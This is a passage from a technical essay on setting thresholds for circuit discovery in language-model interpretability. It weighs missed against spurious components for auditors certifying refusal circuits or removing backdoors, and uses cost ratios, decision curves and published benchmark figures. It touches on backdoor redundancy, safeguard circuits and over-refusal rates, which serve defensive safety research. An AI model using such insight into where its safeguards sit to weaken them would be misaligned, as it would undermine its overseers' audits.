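Circuit training did less well on other tests. On harmful requests from XSTest, a benchmark designed to catch excessive refusal, it reduced the success rate only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while training the whole model reduced it to 50.5%. When Yu, Huang and colleagues used a different training objective on Qwen-2.5-7B, no harmful request from the main benchmark succeeded, whether they trained the circuit, a random set or the whole model. Training the random set also led to fewer needless refusals than training the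 circuit (8.0% against 17.6%).

### When costs do not add up

The simplest way to compare thresholds is to give each missed component one fixed cost and each spurious component another, then add them up. This assumes that the harm from one miss doesn't depend on the others. Tan and colleagues give a way to express what goes wrong when it does. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the effects of corrupting two edges separately and $\delta_{12}$ is the effect of corrupting both, their interaction is

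$$I = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2$$

The two edges' effects are additive when the interaction $I$ is zero. Tan and colleagues show that for small changes to two edges feeding the same input, the interaction depends mainly on how sharply the output curves as that input changes. The interaction vanishes if the output is linear in that input. It is large at an OR gate, where the output changes substantially only if both edges are corrupted.

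Misses can also cancel out. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example in which a circuit takes the XOR of three components' outputs, $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. XOR returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel and the circuit correctly returns $x_2$. The circuit gives wrong answers if a discovery method misses one copy of $x_1$, but correct answers if it misses both.

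Real circuits are unlikely to be this neat, but redundancy is common enough to matter, and its effect depends on what the circuit is used for. Removing only one of a backdoor's two interchangeable copies achieves almost nothing, whereas shielding one of a safeguard's two copies may be enough to keep it working. Yu, Huang and colleagues found that refusal circuits from separate searches of the same model had an overlap of only 0.26, measured as shared components divided by all the components in either circuit. If the circuits are the same size, each contains about 41% of the other. Missing the rest would be serious for somebody certifying refusal but perhaps unimportant for somebody trying to preserve it. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a defence that deliberately creates such redundancy by spreading a safeguard over more neurons, so that it depends less on a few of them.

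At an AND gate, by contrast, a miss may do no harm, because removing either input is enough to disable a backdoor.

Certification is the most demanding case, because one uninspected component is enough to make the claim false. Suppose the true circuit has $n$ components and a method finds each one independently with a probability equal to its recall $R$. The chance that it finds all of them is

$$P(\text{complete}) = R^n$$

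In the test models of Tan and colleagues, EAP-IG had a median recall of 0.929 when it kept 5% of the edges. At that recall, the chance of finding every component is 69% for a circuit with 5 components, 27% for one with 18 (the median size of the true circuits in those models), and below 1% for one with 66 (the size of the largest). An auditor who wanted a 95% chance of finding all 18 would need a recall of about 0.997.

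The estimated chance of returning a complete circuit depends heavily on the independence assumption. At a recall of 0.929, a method misses an average of 1.3 out of 18 components. It could return a complete circuit up to 93% of the time if it finds everything in most models and nothing in a few, but it might never return one if the misses are spread evenly. The median recall gives a rough check on the real figure. It was below 1, so EAP-IG must have missed something in at least half of the 16 test models.

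A fixed cost per miss is a poor fit for a certificate that promises to cover every component, because the first miss already makes the promise false. It works better if the auditor cares about the chance of harm and each miss adds a little to it. If ten misses each have an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, close to the 10% we get by adding.

### Estimating a cost ratio

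A threshold depends on the cost of a miss relative to the cost of a spurious component, so both costs have to be in the same unit. The numbers below are invented and given in staff hours.

Suppose a missed component has a 1% chance of causing a wrong decision, such as releasing a model that the company should have held back, and that a wrong decision costs 5,000 hours to put right. The expected cost of a miss is then

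$$0.01 \times 5{,}000 = 50 \text{ hours}$$

Suppose that in certification, a spurious component takes one hour to review and a miss costs the equivalent of 50 hours. The cost ratio $r$, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a spurious component, is then 50. In removal, suppose that deleting a spurious component makes the model lose some ability that the developer values at 5 hours of work. If a miss costs the same as before, then $r = 10$.

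| Use | Cost of a miss | Cost of a spurious component | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | 50 hours | 1 hour | 50 |
| Removal | 50 hours | 5 hours | 10 |

An auditor can easily measure the hour of review by timing a few reviews. The lost ability is harder to measure, but a developer could delete some randomly chosen components and see how much benchmark scores fall. The 1% is mostly guesswork. Splitting it into parts may help, for instance a 10% chance that the missed component does something the reviewers would have objected to, a 20% chance that this affects the model in use, and a 50% chance that no other safeguard catches it. Those multiply to 1%, but any of them could easily be off by a factor of three.

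$r$ is proportional to this estimate, so an error in the estimate changes $r$ by the same factor. The ratios fall to 5 and 1 if the true chance is 0.1%, and rise to 250 and 50 if it is 5%. The 5,000 hours could also be much too low, particularly if a wrong decision might injure people. Trying a range of ratios therefore seems better than relying on one, as does estimating the chance of harm more carefully if the choice of threshold depends on it.

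### The case for small circuits

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces a discovery method called CircuitLasso, takes the opposite view, stating that spurious edges are generally a bigger problem in practice than missing ones. It gives no argument for this, and its main accuracy score counts the two errors equally, which amounts to setting $r = 1$.

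The choice affects which method looks better. On 16 test models with known circuits, CircuitLasso included an average of 0.44 spurious edges and missed 1.90, while EAP-IG included 0.54 and missed 1.65. CircuitLasso includes 0.10 fewer spurious edges but misses 0.25 more edges, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 0.4 times as bad as a spurious edge. At either of the example ratios, EAP-IG is clearly better.

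Still, one good reason to worry about spurious components is that nobody can review a very large circuit. *CircuitKIT* includes an example from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in which the circuit keeps 825,754 of 1,179,648 neurons. At an hour per neuron, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 400 years to review it. Even at that size, the circuit wasn't sufficient, with a faithfulness of only 0.24 when the other neurons were set to zero.

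A spurious component therefore does more harm when the auditor is short of time. If the auditor has 500 hours and the circuit has 300 components, another 100 spurious ones take 100 hours to review and do no other harm. But if the circuit already has 500 components, each spurious one may push a true one off the list or make the reviewers rush. It can then cause a miss, so the one-hour estimate is far too low.

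The other worry is that edits to a large circuit do collateral damage. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, studied steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs to push its behaviour in some direction. They built the vectors from circuits of different sizes and tried to make Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, less toxic. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less fluent:

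| Edges in the circuit | Reduction in toxicity score | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.169 | 31.6 |
| 30 | 0.229 | 35.8 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 35.0 |
| 100 | 0.242 | 38.4 |
| 179 | 0.244 | 45.3 |

Going from 10 edges to 30 made the steering much more effective. Going from 30 to 179 reduced toxicity by only another 0.015, while perplexity rose by more than a quarter. Most of that rise came after the first 100 edges, and going from 30 to 50 did no measurable harm. A developer could reasonably stop at 30 or 50, but would have little reason to go to 179. (Nobody knows which of these edges are spurious, so the table only shows what it costs to keep adding lower-ranked ones.)

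These are strong arguments against very low thresholds, but they don't show that a spurious component is usually worse than a missed one. In the steering experiment, the smallest circuit also reduced toxicity only three quarters as much as 30 edges did.

It may also be possible to ease the trade-off by making the true circuit smaller. *Circuit Condensation* describes extra training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges. After this training, the circuit needed to recover 90% of the model's accuracy was typically 5.2 times smaller than the smallest one any tested method found in the original model. The reduction varied from 14.2 times on IOI to 1.7 times on a task about Python documentation, and in 8 of 96 runs the circuit didn't shrink. An auditor would have fewer components to review, but the certificate would apply only to the retrained model, so the developer would have to be willing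 to release that model instead of the original.

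## Deriving the threshold from the two costs

A cost ratio is enough to set a threshold if the auditor knows how likely each component is to belong to the mechanism. The invented staff hours gave ratios of 10 for removing a harmful mechanism and 50 for certifying a behaviour. Statisticians and doctors worked out long ago how to turn such a ratio into a cutoff, but not for circuits, so applying their results here is an extrapolation. The worked examples with edges below don't come from any published study.

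### The rule for one component

Take a component that has probability $p$ of being a true one. Let a spurious component cost 1 and a missed component cost $r$. Including the component costs $1-p$ on average, because that is the chance that it is spurious. Leaving it out costs $pr$ on average. Including it is therefore cheaper when

$$1-p < pr, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

This gives a threshold of 9.1% at $r = 10$ and 2.0% at $r = 50$. An auditor who accepts $r = 50$ should include a component even if it is 97% likely to be irrelevant. Similarly, Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

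Doctors know the rule from Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) reviews their version, in which a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1 + B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't.

$B$ and $H$ are differences between two outcomes, which matters when including a true component also has a cost. In the certification example, reviewers spend an hour on each included component, whether or not it is true. Including a true one therefore saves 49 hours rather than 50, and the threshold is 1/50 instead of 1/51. The change is small here, but if a miss cost only two hours, the threshold would be 50% instead of 33%. Elkan found a similar mistake in a bank loan dataset. Its cost table lists a cost for turning away a good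 customer but none for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the rule fails when the probability and the costs depend on each other. If doctors define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent, they count that outcome twice. An auditor could easily make a similar mistake. The 1% chance that a miss leads to a wrong decision assumes that the component is part of the mechanism. If auditors lower that chance because the component may well be irrelevant, they count that doubt twice, once through $r$ and once through $p$.

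The cost of a miss can also vary between components. Missing a connection that can switch off refusals by itself is presumably worse than missing one that makes them slightly less likely. An auditor who can tell these kinds of connection apart could give each kind its own $r$, and so its own threshold.

Pauker and Kassirer later added a third option, ordering another test before deciding, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor then withholds treatment below a lower threshold, treats above an upper one, and tests in between. For circuits, the extra test might be a careful ablation of a single edge. At $r = 50$, a perfect test that cost a tenth as much as a spurious component would be worth running on any edge with a probability between 0.2% and 90%. Real tests make mistakes, which narrows that range.

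### The rule in terms of precision and recall

Auditors seldom know $p$ for a single edge, but many papers report precision $P$ and recall $R$. A circuit misses a share $1-R$ of the true components. It also contains $(1-P)/P$ spurious components for every true one it includes. The loss per true component is therefore

$$r(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

The base rate doesn't appear, so an auditor can compare the published operating points of a method without knowing how many candidates there were.

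Multiplying by the number of true components gives the total loss, which is $r$ times the number missed plus the number of spurious ones. Here it is for the invented model with 100 edges, six of them true:

| Edges kept | Missed | Spurious | Share of true edges among those just added | Loss at $r=1$ | Loss at $r=10$ | Loss at $r=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | – | 6 | 60 | 300 |
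| 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% | **5** | 32 | 152 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 20% | 8 | 26 | 106 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 | 10% | 16 | **25** | 65 |
| 40 | 0 | 34 | 5% | 34 | 34 | **34** |
| 100 | 0 | 94 | 0% | 94 | 94 | 94 |

The best of these six cuts is 5 edges if the two errors are equally bad, 20 if a miss is 10 times as bad, and 40 if it is 50 times as bad.

The rule also has a form for ROC curves. With $\pi$ as the base rate, all points with the same loss lie on a straight line with slope

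$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi r}$$

On a smooth curve that steadily flattens, the best operating point is where the curve has this slope. *Finding the Optimal Threshold* derives the equivalent expression for medical tests. At a base rate of 5.7%, the median in Tan and colleagues' test models, the slope is 1.65 for $r = 10$ and 0.33 for $r = 50$. The point for $r = 50$ is much further up the curve, where recall is higher and spurious edges are more common.

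Metz (1979) explains in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* that when a disease is rare, the false-positive rate has to stay low or almost every positive result will be wrong. When finding every case is of overriding importance, however, doctors should accept more false positives. Safety-relevant circuits are both rare and costly to miss, so these two considerations conflict, and intuition is a poor guide to which is stronger.

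### Lowering the threshold step by step

An auditor can start with a high threshold and lower it one step at a time, looking only at the components each step adds. The share of these components that are true is the marginal precision. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the marginal precision exceeds $1/(1+r)$.

At $r = 10$, the required marginal precision is 9.1%. In the table, the step from 10 edges to 20 has a marginal precision of 10% and the next step has 5%, so the auditor stops at 20. At $r = 50$, the requirement falls to 2.0%, so the auditor continues to 40.

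Comparing a circuit's overall precision, the figure that papers report, with $1/(1+r)$ shows whether the circuit is better than nothing, but not whether it should be smaller. A circuit whose overall precision is exactly $1/(1+r)$ does as much harm through its spurious components as it prevents through its true ones. The first few edges are nearly always good, and they keep overall precision high long after the new edges have become worthless. At $r = 10$, the threshold is 9.1%, and the 40-edge circuit is comfortably above it with an overall precision of 15%. Even a 65-edge circuit passes, although its last 25 edges are all spurious. Its loss is 59, barely better than the 60 for having no circuit at all.

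Marginal precision doesn't always fall smoothly, and then stopping at the first bad step can be a mistake. Suppose that a mechanism has 20 true edges and that a method returns three circuits as the threshold falls:

| Circuit | True | Spurious | Loss at $r=5$ | Loss at $r=10$ | Loss at $r=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | **55** | 105 | 505 |
| B | 11 | 30 | 75 | 120 | 480 |
| C | 18 | 50 | 60 | **70** | **150** |

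Going from A to B adds 1 true edge and 25 spurious ones, a marginal precision of 3.8%. At $r = 10$, an auditor who compared only these two would keep A. But going from A to C adds 8 true edges and 45 spurious ones, a marginal precision of 15%, and cuts the loss by a third.

B isn't the best choice at any cost ratio. A is best when $r$ is below about 5.6, and C is best when it is higher. On a ROC plot, B lies below the straight line from A to C. It therefore lies below the convex hull, the path a string would take if stretched over the top of all the points from the bottom left corner to the top right. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that the lowest loss always belongs to a point on the hull. This is because lines of equal loss are straight, so a point below the line between two others can't beat both of them. An auditor should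 therefore discard points like B before applying the stopping rule.

A coarse set of thresholds can also leave out the best cut. In the 100-edge example, the fifth true edge ranks 12th, so a 12-edge circuit contains as many true edges as a 20-edge circuit, but only 7 spurious edges instead of 15. At $r = 10$ its loss is 17, compared with 25 for the best cut in the table.

### Keeping everything or nothing

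Two strategies need no scores at all. The auditor can keep every component, which costs 1 for each irrelevant one, or keep none, which costs $r$ for each true one. They are equally bad when

$$r = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At a base rate of 6%, keeping every component and keeping none have the same expected cost when a miss costs 15.7 times as much as a false inclusion. Keeping none is better below that ratio, and keeping all is better above it. Medical researchers likewise compare treating all patients with treating none. Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, count a clinical model as useful only if it beats both options, and they estimate the probability that it does. Estimating this probability would also suit circuit discovery methods, since the evidence about them often comes from a handful of test models.

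If a miss is bad enough, the rule can return the whole network, which nobody needs a discovery method to find. In the earlier OR gate example, 2 of the 93 edges tied at zero are true, or 2.2%. That is just above the 2.0% threshold at $r = 50$, so the rule returns all 100 edges.

I think the rule is right here. The scores contain no information about where the last two edges are, and missing them would be worse than reviewing everything, so the circuit adds nothing for this use. The auditor should look for a method that can find those edges, such as Gong and colleagues' conditional ablation, or review the whole model if that is feasible. Lowering $r$ until the circuit looks reasonable would only hide the problem. At $r = 10$, where the threshold is 9.1%, the same scores support a seven-edge circuit, which could still be useful for removal.

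The objection is also weaker in larger networks than it sounds. A circuit with 2% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges omits about 31,840. At $r = 50$, keeping every edge would be better than keeping this circuit only if at least 625 of the omitted edges were true.

Keeping every component may not be feasible, though. For removal, it would mean deleting the entire model, which does far more damage than the sum of many small losses of ability. For certification, the reviewers may run out of time. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) separates decisions made independently from those that share a fixed quota, such as a limited number of intensive-care beds. If reviewers have time for 500 components, they should take the 500 most likely ones, leaving out any whose probability is below $1/(1+r)$. If the 501st is still well above that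 threshold, the auditor has a good reason to ask for more time.

### The cost ratios behind familiar criteria

Researchers who choose a threshold using a standard measure of accuracy are also choosing a cost ratio, often without meaning to. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* proves that for a broad class of measures, the best classifier applies a cutoff to the probability. Each cutoff corresponds to some value of $r$.

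Plain accuracy, the share of components that a method classifies correctly, corresponds to $r = 1$. Flores and colleagues object that this is seldom realistic. Accuracy is especially unhelpful when true components are rare, because with a base rate of 6%, an empty circuit is 94% accurate.

Youden's index is recall minus the false-positive rate. It is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, so it implies $r = (1-\pi)/\pi$, the ratio at which keeping everything and keeping nothing are equally bad. Maximising it means including any component that is more likely to be true than a randomly chosen one. This makes the cost of a miss depend on the number of irrelevant candidates. Adding 900 irrelevant edges to the 100-edge model would raise the implied ratio from 15.7 to 165.7, though a miss would be no more harmful than before. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*,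 accordingly treat Youden's index as a measure of accuracy, not usefulness.

The F-score combines precision and recall in one number, with a parameter $\beta$ that gives recall more weight when it is above 1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R} = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{true components kept}}{\beta^2 \times \text{all true components} + \text{components kept}}$$

Adding a component with probability $p$ raises the numerator by $(1+\beta^2)p$ on average and the denominator by 1. To a good approximation, this improves the score if $(1+\beta^2)p$ is larger than the current score. At the best cut, with score $F^*$, the auditor is therefore including components whose probability exceeds

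$$\frac{F^*}{1+\beta^2}, \quad \text{which implies} \quad r = \frac{1+\beta^2}{F^*} - 1$$

The implied cost ratio thus depends on how good the method is. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio is 1 for a perfect method but 3 for a method whose best score is 0.5, so two researchers who both maximise $F_1$ may weigh the same errors quite differently.

For the 100-edge example, with a free choice of cut, the criteria compare as follows:

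| Criterion | Includes a component if $p$ exceeds | Implied $r$ | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 1 | 2 or 4 |
| $F_1$ | 31% | 2.3 | 7 |
| $F_2$ | 14% | 6.2 | 12 |
| Youden's index | 6% | 15.7 | 12 |
| Cost rule at $r=50$ | 2% | 50 | 40 |

None of the standard measures comes close to the example ratio for certification.

Medicine has a measure that lets users choose the ratio. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin start from the probability of disease at which a patient would opt for treatment, because it reflects how the patient weighs a missed disease against unnecessary treatment. They then calculate a "net benefit". For $n$ candidates and a threshold probability of $1/(1+r)$, it is

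$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives} - \text{false positives}/r}{n}$$

Maximising net benefit is the same as minimising the loss used above. A decision curve shows net benefit over a range of thresholds, so readers with different priorities can each find their own threshold.

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate net benefit with a hypothetical study of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. Of every 100 men, 10 have a high-grade cancer that needs early treatment. A second test detects 4 of these cancers and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90 men. If a doctor would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, a miss is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of the second test is then $4 - 9/9 = 3$ per 100 men, as good as finding three cancers with no unnecessary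 biopsies. Doing a biopsy on everyone gives $10 - 90/9 = 0$, the same as doing none.

By the same figures, using the second test is better than doing no biopsies if a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and better than doing a biopsy on everyone if a miss is less than 13.5 times as bad. A man who considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad should skip the test and have the biopsy. The test is just as accurate for him, but it misses six cancers in ten, which is too many given his priorities.

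### Capping the miss rate instead

Some people will refuse to put a number on how bad it is to miss a safety-relevant component. They can instead set a maximum miss rate and then include as few spurious components as possible. The idea goes back to Neyman and Pearson (1933), whose method fixes the rate of one error and finds the test that minimises the other. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, they compared the two errors of a statistical test to those of a court, which may convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. Which is worse depends on the punishment and the danger to the public, among other things, and they thought that the balance "must be left to the investigator".

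Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test applies a cutoff to the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For a circuit, this is how common a given score is among true components, divided by how common it is among irrelevant ones. The likelihood ratio determines $p$ once we know the base rate:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

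Capping the miss rate therefore implies a range of cost ratios. In the 100-edge example, a cap of 20% means finding at least five of the six true edges, which takes 12 edges. That cut has the lowest loss when the cost ratio $r$ is between 4 and 27. A cap of 10% means finding all six, which takes 40 edges and makes sense only if $r$ is at least 27. An auditor who finds a ratio that high implausible might reconsider the cap.

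A cap on misses does not limit the length of the list. If the last true component ranks near the bottom, a strict cap forces the auditor to keep almost everything, whereas under the cost rule the auditor would accept the miss at a moderate $r$.

Neyman and Pearson assume that the investigator knows both probability distributions. An auditor has to estimate them from a few test models, and a method that missed 5% of the true components in those models might miss 10% in general. Conformal risk control, a technique that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a margin for this. Suppose the auditor has $n$ models with known circuits, and let $\ell_i(t)$ be the share of true components that the method misses in model $i$ at threshold $t$. For a maximum miss rate $\alpha$, the auditor picks the highest threshold that satisfies

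$$\frac{\ell_1(t) + \dots + \ell_n(t) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 in the numerator covers the worst case, in which the method misses everything in the new model. The expected miss rate in the new model is then at most $\alpha$. This holds for any number of test models and any distribution of scores, under two conditions. First, the new model must be exchangeable with the test models, as if all were drawn from the same pool in random order. Second, lowering the threshold must never remove a true component. A ranked list guarantees this, but ACDC does not, because its search can take a different path at each $\tau$.

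The margin is large when there are few test models. With 16, the left-hand side is at least $1/17$, or 5.9%, even if the method misses nothing, so an auditor who wanted a 5% cap would have to keep the whole network. Keeping less would require at least 19 test models, or at least 99 for a 1% cap.

The guarantee also applies only to the average, so a method with an expected miss rate of 10% could miss nothing in nine models and everything in the tenth. For certification, where a single miss makes the claim false, the auditor could set $\ell_i$ to 1 if the method misses anything in model $i$ and to 0 otherwise. The formula then limits the chance of returning an incomplete circuit. With 16 test models and a 10% cap, the auditor would have to choose a threshold at which the method finds every true component in all 16.

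The three approaches need different inputs:

| Approach | What the auditor decides | What the auditor has to learn from test models |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | The cost ratio | The probability that components near the threshold are true |
| Neyman–Pearson | The maximum miss rate | The distribution of scores among true and irrelevant components |
| Conformal risk control | The maximum miss rate | The miss rate at each threshold, in enough comparable models |

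### Turning scores into probabilities

The scores that discovery methods produce aren't the probabilities that the cost rule requires. An EAP score of 0.02, for example, doesn't mean that the edge has a 2% chance of belonging to the mechanism, and the same score could be high on one task and low on another.

To convert scores into probabilities, an auditor can run the method on models with known circuits and group the edges by rank, such as the top 1%, the next 1% and so on. The share of true edges in each group is both an estimate of $p$ for edges of that rank and the marginal precision of adding that group. If a lower group has a larger share than the one above it, merging the two removes the same kind of dent that discarding circuit B did. Probabilities are calibrated if they match the observed shares, so that about 10% of the edges with $p = 0.1$ are true.

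A good ranking doesn't guarantee good probabilities. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by 10. The AUROC stays the same because the patients are still in the same order, but a man with a 40% risk hears that it is 4% and turns down a biopsy he should have had. Elkan describes a milder case, in which a simple type of classifier tends to rank examples correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For this case, Elkan suggests finding the cutoff by experiment. An auditor can do the same by choosing the rank with the lowest loss in the test models, without estimating $p$ for every edge.

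Either way, the result depends on the base rate in the test models. Elkan gives a correction for a different base rate, assuming that the score distributions for true and irrelevant components each stay the same. The correction multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. Suppose edges of a certain rank are true 10% of the time in test models with a base rate of 5.7%. In a model with a base rate of 1%, edges with the same likelihood ratio would be true only 1.8% of the time. The auditor should include the edges at $r = 10$ in the first case, but shouldn't include them even at $r = 50$ in the second.

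Low thresholds are also hard to estimate precisely. If 2% of the edges in a group of 250 are true, the group has only five true edges, and chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The auditor could easily mistake a group at 1% for one at 2%.

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, studied how to choose a threshold when the probabilities may be wrong by a known amount. They chose the threshold that limits the worst possible regret, meaning the loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight. When one error is much worse than the other, this threshold can differ from the usual one. For example, treating a patient with a predicted risk of 4% may be safer even if the usual threshold is 5%, because underestimating the risk could do much more harm than overestimating it. In tests on brain injury data, they found realistic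 cases in which the more cautious threshold led to better decisions.

A rough calculation for a single edge shows how demanding this is at high cost ratios. Suppose the auditor estimates that an edge has almost no chance of being true, but the estimate could be too low by as much as $e$. Including the edge wastes at most 1 unit. Leaving it out could cost up to $e(1+r) - 1$ more than including it, which exceeds 1 when $e$ is larger than $2/(1+r)$. At $r = 10$, the estimate can be off by 18 percentage points before an auditor guarding against the worst case would have to include the edge. At $r = 50$, the limit is 3.9 points, and if the estimates could be off by more than that, this auditor couldn't leave out any edge.

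## Thresholds computed from published precision and recall

To set a threshold for a real discovery method, an auditor needs its precision and recall at several circuit sizes, and nobody can measure those without knowing the true circuit. Some papers use circuits that researchers found by hand instead. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, treats them as the correct answer when it compares methods on GPT-2 small by their true- and false-positive rates at ten sizes. Hand-found circuits are a poor substitute because they can be incomplete. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations of GPT-2 small's nodes on the IOI task and found that some nodes outside the published circuit affected the output more than some inside it.

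Tan and colleagues instead tested discovery methods on small transformers trained to contain a known circuit. They report median precision and recall at ten sizes across 16 held-out model–task pairs. They don't weigh missed components against wrongly included ones, so the losses and cost ratios below are new calculations from their figures.

### Building a model with a known circuit

Most of the test models come from InterpBench, a collection of 86 transformers that Gupta and colleagues built. Nearly all of them start as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. One program detects spam by looking for certain keywords, and another returns the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A compiler called Tracr turns each program into the weights of a transformer whose circuit is known exactly. But compiled models look very different from trained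 ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, so a discovery method could do well on them for reasons that don't apply to trained models.

Gupta and colleagues therefore train a second transformer to copy the compiled one, including its internal steps. They match each attention head and MLP in the compiled model to one in the same layer of the new model, which has spare heads. Then they run both models on one input, but give a matched pair of components the values they would have on another input. Training penalises the new model when its output differs from the compiled model's.

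This trains the matched components to perform their functions, but the spare ones can still do part of the work. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a further penalty for any change in the output when a spare component's activation is replaced. They trained the 16 main models until both tests gave perfect results on validation data. The finished models also behave more like normally trained ones. When the researchers pruned models with ACDC at a range of thresholds, the accuracy of the finished models correlated at 0.80 with that of normally trained models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models.

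The circuits in these models are probably close to correct. In the 16 main models, replacing one spare component's activation with its value on another input changed the output at most 9% of the time, and usually never. But in a model that compares the shares of opening and closing tokens, setting the median spare component's activation to zero changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but say that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable.

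The benchmark's labels may also miss backup components. The penalty for the main models involved one spare component at a time, so it may not have prevented two spare components from covering for each other. To discourage such backups in 69 models added later, the researchers replaced a random half of the spare components at once. If any backups remain in the main models, the benchmark counts them as spurious, but an auditor who needs a complete circuit should count them as true.

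Tan and colleagues took 15 of their 16 held-out pairs from InterpBench and trained the other one themselves by the same procedure. For this purpose, 48 InterpBench models were near-duplicates, each with the same circuit as one of eight that the researchers kept. The held-out models have between 110 and 1,520 edges, with a median of 262, and the true circuits have between 2 and 66. The median circuit contains 5.7% of its model's edges.

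### EAP-IG

These are the median precision and recall of three methods at the five sizes that matter here:

| Edges kept, at most | EAP-IG precision | EAP-IG recall | ACDC precision | ACDC recall | EAP precision | EAP recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2% | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.310 | 0.096 | 0.633 | 0.450 |
| 5% | 0.477 | 0.929 | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.387 | 0.718 |
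| 10% | 0.289 | 1.000 | 0.343 | 0.978 | 0.228 | 0.854 |
| 20% | 0.142 | 1.000 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.130 | 1.000 |

The zeros in the top row are weak evidence about the methods. In a model with 262 edges, a 1% circuit has room for only two edges, and an empty circuit counts as having zero precision.

The loss is again $r$ times the misses plus the spurious edges, both counted per true edge in the mechanism. At 2%, EAP-IG finds half of the true edges, so it misses 0.50. A precision of 0.444 means that it includes 1.25 spurious edges for each true edge it finds, which makes 0.63 for each true edge in the mechanism. Doing the same for the other sizes gives these losses:

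| Edges kept | Missed | Spurious | Loss at $r=1$ | Loss at $r=10$ | Loss at $r=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | **1.00** | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.13 | 5.63 | 25.63 |
| 5% | 0.071 | 1.02 | 1.09 | **1.73** | 4.57 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 2.46 | **2.46** |
| 20% | 0.00 | 6.04 | 6.04 | 6.04 | 6.04 |
| All | 0.00 | 16.54 | 16.54 | 16.54 | 16.54 |

If the two errors are equally bad, the auditor should keep nothing. The 5% circuit becomes worthwhile at

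$$r = \frac{1.02}{1 - 0.071} \approx 1.1$$

and it remains the best choice until

$$r = \frac{2.46 - 1.02}{0.071} \approx 20$$

Above that, the 10% circuit is best. The 2% circuit is never best, because it beats the 5% circuit only when $r$ is below about 0.9, where an empty circuit is better than both.

Looking only at the edges each step adds gives the same answer. For every true edge in the mechanism, going from 5% to 10% adds 0.071 true edges and 1.44 spurious ones, so about 4.7% of the new edges are true. An auditor removing a harmful mechanism, with an example cost ratio of 10, needs at least 9.1% of the new edges to be true and should stop at 5%. For certification, with an example ratio of 50, the auditor needs only 2.0% and should go on to 10%. By these medians, going from 10% to 20% adds no true edges, so no cost ratio would justify it.

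For a mechanism of 18 edges, the 5% circuit would miss 1.3 edges on average and include about 18 spurious ones, while the 10% circuit would miss none and include about 44 spurious ones. Under the invented figures for certification, the larger circuit requires 26 more hours of review but avoids misses valued at 64 hours.

The decision doesn't require a precise cost ratio. The ratio of 50 came from a guess that a missed component has a 1% chance of causing a wrong decision. The auditor would still choose the 10% circuit for any true chance above 0.4%. For removal, the 5% circuit stays best between about 0.1% and 2%. An auditor whose estimate is wrong by a factor of two would reach the same decision in both cases, although for removal a true chance of 2% is at the upper limit of the range.

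### ACDC and EAP

The same calculation for the other two methods gives quite different thresholds:

| Method | Keep nothing | Keep 2% | Keep 5% | Keep 10% | Keep 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | $r$ below 1.1 | Never | 1.1 to 20 | Above 20 | Never |
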